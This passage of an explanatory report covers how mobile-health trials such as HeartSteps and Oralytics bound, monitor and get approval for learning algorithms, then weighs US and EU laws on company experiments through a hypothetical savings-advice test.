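This design works for effects that appear quickly. It can't easily show whether the app makes people healthier over a year, because everyone in the trial has the app. The 7,770 choices also provide less information than one choice from each of 7,770 people would, since one person's responses tend to be similar.

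The first trial gave strong evidence that suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. The team used data from this trial to set the learning algorithm's starting estimates in the next one, so the algorithm didn't have to repeat all the exploration with new participants.

### Why the probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8

The later HeartSteps algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling, so its probability of sending a suggestion would normally approach 0 or 1 as evidence builds. In the trial that Ghosh and colleagues analysed, the designers kept that probability between 0.2 and 0.8 whenever the person was available.

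These bounds make the advice worse by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a suggestion leads to 100 more steps on average than no suggestion, and the algorithm already has enough data to establish this. Over 100 decisions, it still withholds about 20 suggestions, and the person walks about 2,000 fewer steps than if it had sent them all. If suggestions made this person walk less, the algorithm would still send about 20 of them. In general, the expected loss is the number of decisions times the minimum probability times the difference between the two actions' average results.

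In return, the researchers get a better estimate of how well suggestions work. The last column of the table assumes that half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 400.

| Probability of the better action | Times the app picks the worse one | Steps lost | Standard error of the estimated effect, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 500 | 184 |
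| 1 | 0 | 0 | No estimate possible |

Raising the probability of a suggestion from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 3,000 steps and makes the estimate only a little worse. Raising it to 0.95 adds another 1,500 steps but nearly doubles the error. At 1, every half hour would include a suggestion, so the algorithm would have no comparison and couldn't detect whether the suggestions had stopped working. Even at 0.8, the error is as large as the effect, so 100 decisions by one person give only weak evidence about the effect. With 91 people who all respond alike, the error would fall to about 10 steps.

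The bounds also help analysts who reweight the records to evaluate a different policy. With a minimum probability of 0.2, no response counts more than five times, whereas some clicks in the earlier sports story example counted 50 times.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the bounds probably reduced the participants' short-term benefit while making the data more useful for designing the next version. Early in the trial, a HeartSteps participant may gain from the exploration, because the algorithm uses their data to improve their own suggestions. By the last day, only other people can gain from it, but the bounds still apply. In Oralytics, exploration with early participants could also benefit those who joined later, because the algorithm pooled everyone's data.

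### Keeping the prompts bearable

Too many prompts can make people ignore the app or delete it. HeartSteps sends nothing if the phone's sensors suggest that the person is driving. It also keeps a running score of recent messages. At each decision time, it multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a message since the last decision time. Constant messages would push the score towards 20, while a message at one decision time in five would keep it around 4.

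The algorithm uses this score to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce future rewards. It then sets the probability of sending one based on the chance that the immediate benefit exceeds that loss. Suppose it estimates the benefit at 0.3 on its reward scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it expects no future loss, the chance that the benefit exceeds zero is 93%, but the upper bound limits the probability of sending a suggestion to 80%. If the estimated future loss is 0.2, the chance that the benefit exceeds it is 69%, so the algorithm sends a suggestion with that probability.

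This didn't always work well in the pilot, when the lower bound was still 0.1. One participant responded strongly at first, but the effect began to fade around July 10, and the probability of a suggestion didn't start to fall until July 16. For another participant, the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too high and began revising the algorithm. But the trial that Ghosh and colleagues analysed used a higher minimum of 0.2, so someone who is always available would get an average of at least one suggestion a day, however little the suggestions help.

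Asking people for information can also burden them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) tested this in simulations based on HeartSteps data. Always asking worked best when questions did no harm, and an algorithm that learned when to ask came close. But when questions slightly reduced people's commitment to being active, never asking worked best, because the learning algorithm had to cause some harm before it could detect it.

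### When the software fails

Oralytics had three backup procedures:

1. Each morning, the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of the person's 70 days. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one.
2. If the system couldn't prepare a schedule properly, it decided each prompt with a 50% chance.
3. If data were missing or damaged, the algorithm left them out of its update.

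The trial needed all three. The learning software went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. A separate fault ruined the data from 7 of the 79 participants.

Using a coin flip to decide whether to send a brushing reminder keeps the data useful during a fault, but it is a safe default only because neither the reminder nor its absence is likely to hurt anyone. An app that advised people on insulin doses would need to fall back on a doctor's instructions.

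*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recommends sorting faults by severity. Red faults harm the participants' experience or the value of the data, for example by sending far too many prompts. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from using its latest rules. Green faults only need to be documented so that analysts can allow for them later. In a similar trial of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use among young adults, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the learning software didn't receive the update, so it gave one participant a decision meant for another. Monitoring detected no unreasonable number of prompts or probability outside the permitted range in either trial.

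### What the algorithms learned

In the HeartSteps pilot, eight participants took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than they had in their first week, before they got the app. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the pilot had no control group and the app's other features might have helped.

Ghosh and colleagues examined whether the algorithm had really adapted to individuals. Because a randomized algorithm can appear to find a pattern by luck, they built a simulated version of each participant for whom suggestions made no difference, and ran the algorithm on them 500 times. Of the 63 real participants with enough reliable data, 18 had one action that the algorithm nearly always considered better. About a fifth of the simulated trials had at least 18 such people, so that number alone could be luck. But for 17 of the real 18, the better action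 was to send a suggestion, and no simulated trial had that many people for whom sending was better. The algorithm had probably learned something real about many of these 18 participants, though not necessarily all.

It also seemed to learn that suggestions worked better at times of day when a person's step count had been relatively steady over the past week. The designers had expected app use to matter too, but the simulations did not support this.

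Trella, Zhang and colleagues used the same method on 16 situations in Oralytics. The algorithm learned that a prompt helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that a prompt didn't help in the morning when someone was already brushing well and using the app. In a third situation, it appeared to have learned that prompts helped, but this was probably due to chance.

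These results are about when to send a prompt. Everyone in the Oralytics trial had the app, so the trial couldn't show whether people brush better with it than without it. A larger trial meant to answer that is due to enrol 230 people between January 2026 and September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. All of them will get the toothbrush and use an app to record their brushing, but only one group will get the coaching.

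### Consent to an algorithm that will change

Oralytics accepted only adults who consented to ten weeks of data collection on their brushing at home, and the University of California, Los Angeles approved the protocol and consent procedures. The University of Southern California's board did the same for a later, year-long HeartSteps trial before anyone enrolled. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* adds that the researchers pay participants and interview them at the end about their experience.

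Telling people that an app sends prompts partly at random does little to spoil this kind of experiment, because they don't notice when a prompt is withheld, and the sensors record their steps or brushing either way. Researchers therefore don't need the secrecy that the Zurich team considered essential. But participants could still assume that every prompt is the app's best advice. A good consent form would explain that the app will sometimes send a prompt predicted to be useless, or withhold one predicted to help.

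The board can approve only the process that will produce the algorithm's final decision rule, because the rule itself doesn't exist when the study begins. That process includes the possible messages, the decision times, the reward, the update schedule and the limits. From these, a reviewer could work out that HeartSteps would send an average of one to four suggestions a day to someone who was always available, whatever the algorithm learned.

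For this to work, the process has to stay the same during the trial. The US National Institutes of Health funded Oralytics and requires researchers to register such trials in advance. Trella, Zhang and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm is part of the treatment, so they had to register it too and avoid improvised changes. The team therefore finalized the algorithm before the main trial in autumn 2023. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that they had tried a pilot version on ten people that spring.

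Reviewers should examine the algorithm's reward as closely as its messages. MiWaves was meant to reduce cannabis use, but its reward measured engagement with the app and its prompts. This could do little harm in a 30-day trial with supportive messages, but in a commercial app with no end date, the same reward could favour whatever keeps people using the app.

### Applying the model to commercial services

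A company with millions of users doesn't need to experiment on all of them. If 1% of a service's 100 million users volunteered, it would have about 11,000 times as many participants as the HeartSteps trial. But volunteers may differ from other users. Oralytics required participants to have a smartphone, home Wi-Fi and fluent English, and excluded people whose living situation was too erratic for reliable data. Its results may not apply to the patients it excluded, and a company would have to check whether its volunteers differ from its other users in similar ways.

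A large number of options is a harder problem. With two options, a minimum probability of 0.2 for each leaves the algorithm 0.6 to allocate. With five options, the same minimums add up to 1, so the choice is completely random. With a million videos, any workable minimum would be so small that most videos would hardly ever appear. A platform could instead randomize between a few general rules, such as whether to fill a slot with a familiar subject or a new one. It could then improve its rules, but it wouldn't learn which new videos are good.

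Giving every option a minimum probability is also acceptable only if every option is acceptable. An app can skip one in five walking reminders without harm, but withholding TikTok's safeguard from distressed teenagers at the same rate could hurt them. HeartSteps deals with its main safety risk by excluding people who are driving before it randomizes. A chatbot could rule out emergencies, then randomize between asking a question first and answering at once. Approving everything it might say would be much harder, and Trella, Ghosh and colleagues warn that the unpredictability of language models will require new kinds of monitoring.

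Commercial systems also change much faster than HeartSteps. The HeartSteps team analyses each trial before starting the next, and has used the results to remove ineffective messages and change the reward. Gazi and colleagues stress that such changes need human oversight. Cursor has released new versions of its coding assistant as often as every five hours, which leaves no time for a full review of each one. A company could update its system that often and still follow the HeartSteps model if it fixed the options, reward and limits in advance, let the algorithm learn within them, and sought a new review only before changing them.

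## Laws and bills on experiments by companies

The Common Rule doesn't require most companies to get a review board's approval before they test advice on their customers. Other laws may restrict these tests, though lawmakers wrote most of those laws to address other problems, such as false advertising or the misuse of personal data.

Suppose a large technology company offers an assistant that normally recommends an ordinary savings account to its 10 million users. The company is considering a new plan that locks money away for a year and charges a penalty for early withdrawal. Depending on how many people withdraw early, the plan is equally likely to leave the average user $100 better off or $200 worse off, an expected loss of $50. To find out which, the assistant recommends the plan to a random 2% of users, or 200,000 people. If they all follow the advice, their total expected loss is $10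 million. But if the plan proves better, the company can recommend it to everyone, and users could gain up to $1 billion in each later year.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the savings test |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Bans it if it misleads users or causes substantial harm they can't avoid |
| Maryland's research law | In force | Requires review, and usually consent, if the test counts as research |
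| DETOUR Act (US bill) | Never passed | The 2021 version would have required consent, but not the 2023 version |
| EU AI Act, rules on real-world testing | In force since August 2026 | None, because savings advice isn't a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Bans it only if it is manipulative or deceptive and likely to do significant harm |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Applies only if the assistant is part of an online platform or search engine |
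| EU data protection law | In force | Limits how the company uses personal data, but not which plan it recommends |

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Calling the new plan "the best choice for you" would be false, because the company expects the user to do worse. Recommending the plan without comment is less clearly deceptive, but most people would assume that an assistant recommends what it expects to suit them. If the assistant said that the company was testing the plan and expected it to do slightly worse, it would not be deceiving the user, even without a consent form.

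A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. Under the legal test Kuhs quotes, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A loss of $50 is small for one person, but the FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Users who don't know about a risk also can't reasonably avoid it.

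Weighing benefits against losses favours the company, since a 50% chance of gaining $1 billion a year is worth far more than the expected loss of $10 million. But the test didn't need 200,000 people. If individual results have a standard deviation of $1,000, putting 1,000 people on the new plan would measure its average effect with a standard error of about $32, which is easily enough to tell a gain of $100 from a loss of $200. The FTC could argue that nearly all of the expected loss produced no useful knowledge.

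Kuhs objects that people harmed by online experiments can get redress only case by case. Someone outside the company has to discover the experiment and complain, as EPIC did about Facebook. Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. The FTC has no authority over banks, but financial regulators enforce similar bans against them. If the plan included shares or funds, an investment adviser's duty to act in the client's best interest would be a bigger obstacle than any of these rules.

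### Maryland's research law

Since 2002, a Maryland statute has required anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for the research. Facebook's lack of federal funding would therefore be no defence there. Grimmelmann and Henry argued in 2014 that the statute covered both Facebook's and OkCupid's experiments, but Maryland isn't publicly known to have enforced it against either company.

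The statute keeps the federal definition of research, so the company would probably say it was only improving its own product. That claim would be harder to defend if the company planned to publish a paper on how withdrawal penalties affect saving. The federal advisory committee's 2022 opinion on algorithms meant for use on other people also counts against the company, though it isn't binding.

If the test is research, the company needs a review board's approval and either consent or a waiver to include people in Maryland. A waiver would be hard to justify, because a company with 10 million users could practicably recruit a thousand volunteers. But the company could leave Maryland residents out of the test. The state has about 1.8% of the US population, so if the assistant's users are spread evenly across the country, only about 3,600 of the 200,000 people in the test live there.

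### The DETOUR Act

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act would have set national rules for the largest companies. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2019, 2021 and 2023. BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 1084* records no Senate votes on the 2019 version, and ProPublica's *S.3330* lists no major action on the 2021 version after its introduction on December 7. The papers for a House committee meeting on December 9 included a matching bill (US House of Representatives, 2021), but it didn't become law either. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

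The US Senate's *DETOUR Act* (2021) defined a behavioural or psychological experiment as "the study, including through human experimentation, of overt or observable actions" or of mental phenomena inferred from behaviour. Unlike the Common Rule, it didn't require the study to aim at generalizable knowledge. It would therefore have covered ordinary product tests, including the savings test, if the company's online service had more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period.

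Such a company couldn't have divided users into groups for an experiment without each user's informed consent, and accepting general terms of service wouldn't have counted. At least every 90 days, it would have had to tell participants the general purpose of its experiments and tell the public about any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. If it found that it had obtained consent improperly, it would have had to delete the data unless it got valid consent within two business days. A review board could have changed or rejected any experiment. The company would have chosen the board's members but had to report their names, pay and conflicts of interest to the FTC, which would have made rules to protect their independence.

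Critics thought such rules went too far. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* argued that the bill massively extended the agency's authority. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Could Make It Illegal for Online Platforms to Exploit* noted that the consent rule could affect how companies test their designs. The 2021 bill had a safe harbour for minor changes in style, layout or text, but it concerned whether a change impairs users' choices, so it's unclear whether a company could have tested such a change without consent.

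The US Senate's *DETOUR Act* of 2023 was much narrower. It covered only experiments with interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions" of users. That would probably include Facebook's experiment, but not the savings test or LinkedIn's contact suggestions. TikTok's holdout probably wouldn't be covered either, because its recorded purpose was to measure daily use. For experiments it did cover, the bill was stricter about age. People under 17 couldn't give valid consent, so companies couldn't have included them.

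Neither version would have dealt clearly with bandits, because both restricted dividing users into groups and a bandit needn't form fixed ones.

### The AI Act's rules on testing

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, an annotated copy of the amended text, sets out the conditions for testing a high-risk AI system on people before its launch:

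- The company submits a plan to the national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with a possible extension of another six.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and have their data deleted.
- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.
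- The company is liable for any damage the test causes.

*Article 61* also requires companies to give participants a copy of their dated consent and tell them how to have a recommendation reversed. To meet these conditions, the company in the savings example would probably have to refund any withdrawal penalties.

A savings assistant doesn't have to meet the conditions in Article 60 of the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not savings advice. Even for a high-risk assistant, the article covers only tests before launch. A company would therefore need consent under Article 60 for a six-month trial of such an assistant before launch, but not for years of experiments on paying customers afterwards.

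The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and let member states allow similar tests for others, such as vehicles. It also delayed most requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses on the list and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

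The testing rules weren't delayed and have applied since August 2, 2026. But until the later dates, a company can launch a high-risk system without meeting most of the Act's requirements for such systems, so it has little reason to seek approval and consent to test one first.

### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans certain manipulative systems, whether or not they are high-risk. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers a system only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

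Calling the new plan "the best choice for you" could meet the first two conditions, because it might lead people to choose a plan they would otherwise have refused. But an average loss of $50 probably isn't significant harm. The harm might be significant if the penalty left some people unable to pay their rent.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Suppose the assistant learned that people in debt withdrew early most often, which made their results the most informative, and so it sent the plan mainly to them. Doing so would come closer to breaking the law than choosing users at random.

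The 2026 amendments left both bans unchanged but strengthened enforcement. They gave the European Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain the system and keep records. An investigator could use those powers to find out whether an AI adviser had recommended an option it rated as worse, which outsiders couldn't establish about Waze.

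### Platforms, consumers and personal data

If the assistant is part of an online platform, the Digital Services Act requires the company to describe the main factors behind its recommendations. The company could argue that a test on 2% of users isn't one of them. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, take steps to reduce them, and undergo independent audits. The European Parliament and Council describe these duties as the starting point for assessing AI built into these services.

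The Digital Services Act lists testing recommender systems among the ways to reduce risk, so it encourages experiments. It doesn't require users' consent to them. But a platform that withheld a safeguard from 10% of its users, as TikTok did in the United States, would have to explain how this was consistent with its duty to reduce the risk.

The EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices are a more direct obstacle to the savings test than the AI Act is. They ban misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change a consumer's decision to buy something, and they don't require proof of significant harm.

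The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the company links a user's plan to their later savings. The company needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent or its own legitimate interests, and must explain why it is using the data. If it relies on legitimate interests, users can usually object. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An assistant that only recommends a plan probably doesn't make such decisions, but one that moves the money itself might.

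Classifying a company's test as research triggers review and consent requirements in Maryland, but in the EU it can relax certain GDPR rules, such as the limits on reusing data for a new purpose. The GDPR's broad definition of scientific research includes some privately funded work.

### Would consent rules discourage testing?

One objection to rules like the DETOUR Act's is that they make it easier to change a service for everyone than to test the change on a few people. Under the 2021 bill, the company would have needed consent to try the new plan on 2% of users, but not to recommend it to all 10 million without an experiment. Recommending it to everyone would raise the expected first-year loss from $10 million to $500 million. Meyer's complaint that people object to tests of policies they would otherwise accept is most convincing in this case.

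A company that expects the new plan to be worse, though, would probably keep recommending the ordinary account rather than launch the new plan for everyone, and users would never find out whether they could do better. That is also a loss, but the company could avoid it and still ask for consent. It could recruit 2,000 volunteers and assign half to each plan. The standard error would be about $45, still small enough to give a clear answer. Paying every volunteer $50 would cost $100,000, a hundredth of the expected loss from the hidden test.

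It could check for differences between volunteers and other users as it introduced the plan more widely.

The objection is stronger when a service needs millions of people to detect a tiny effect. Asking viewers to consent to each uncertain video would also end most exploration of the kind Google described.

Testing doesn't always protect users. Polonioli and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that companies adopted many of the manipulative designs now common online after A/B tests. If consent rules had discouraged those tests, users might have been better off.

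The 2021 bill's main weakness was that it required consent for every test that divided users into groups, however harmless. A better rule would require consent when a company gives people advice it expects to be worse for them, gives them false information, or withholds something it believes protects them. Tests of button colours and LinkedIn's early experiments wouldn't need consent under this rule, but the savings test, OkCupid's false scores and TikTok's holdout would. Companies would also have to record what they expected before each test, because otherwise they could avoid the rule by claiming afterwards that they didn't know which option was better.
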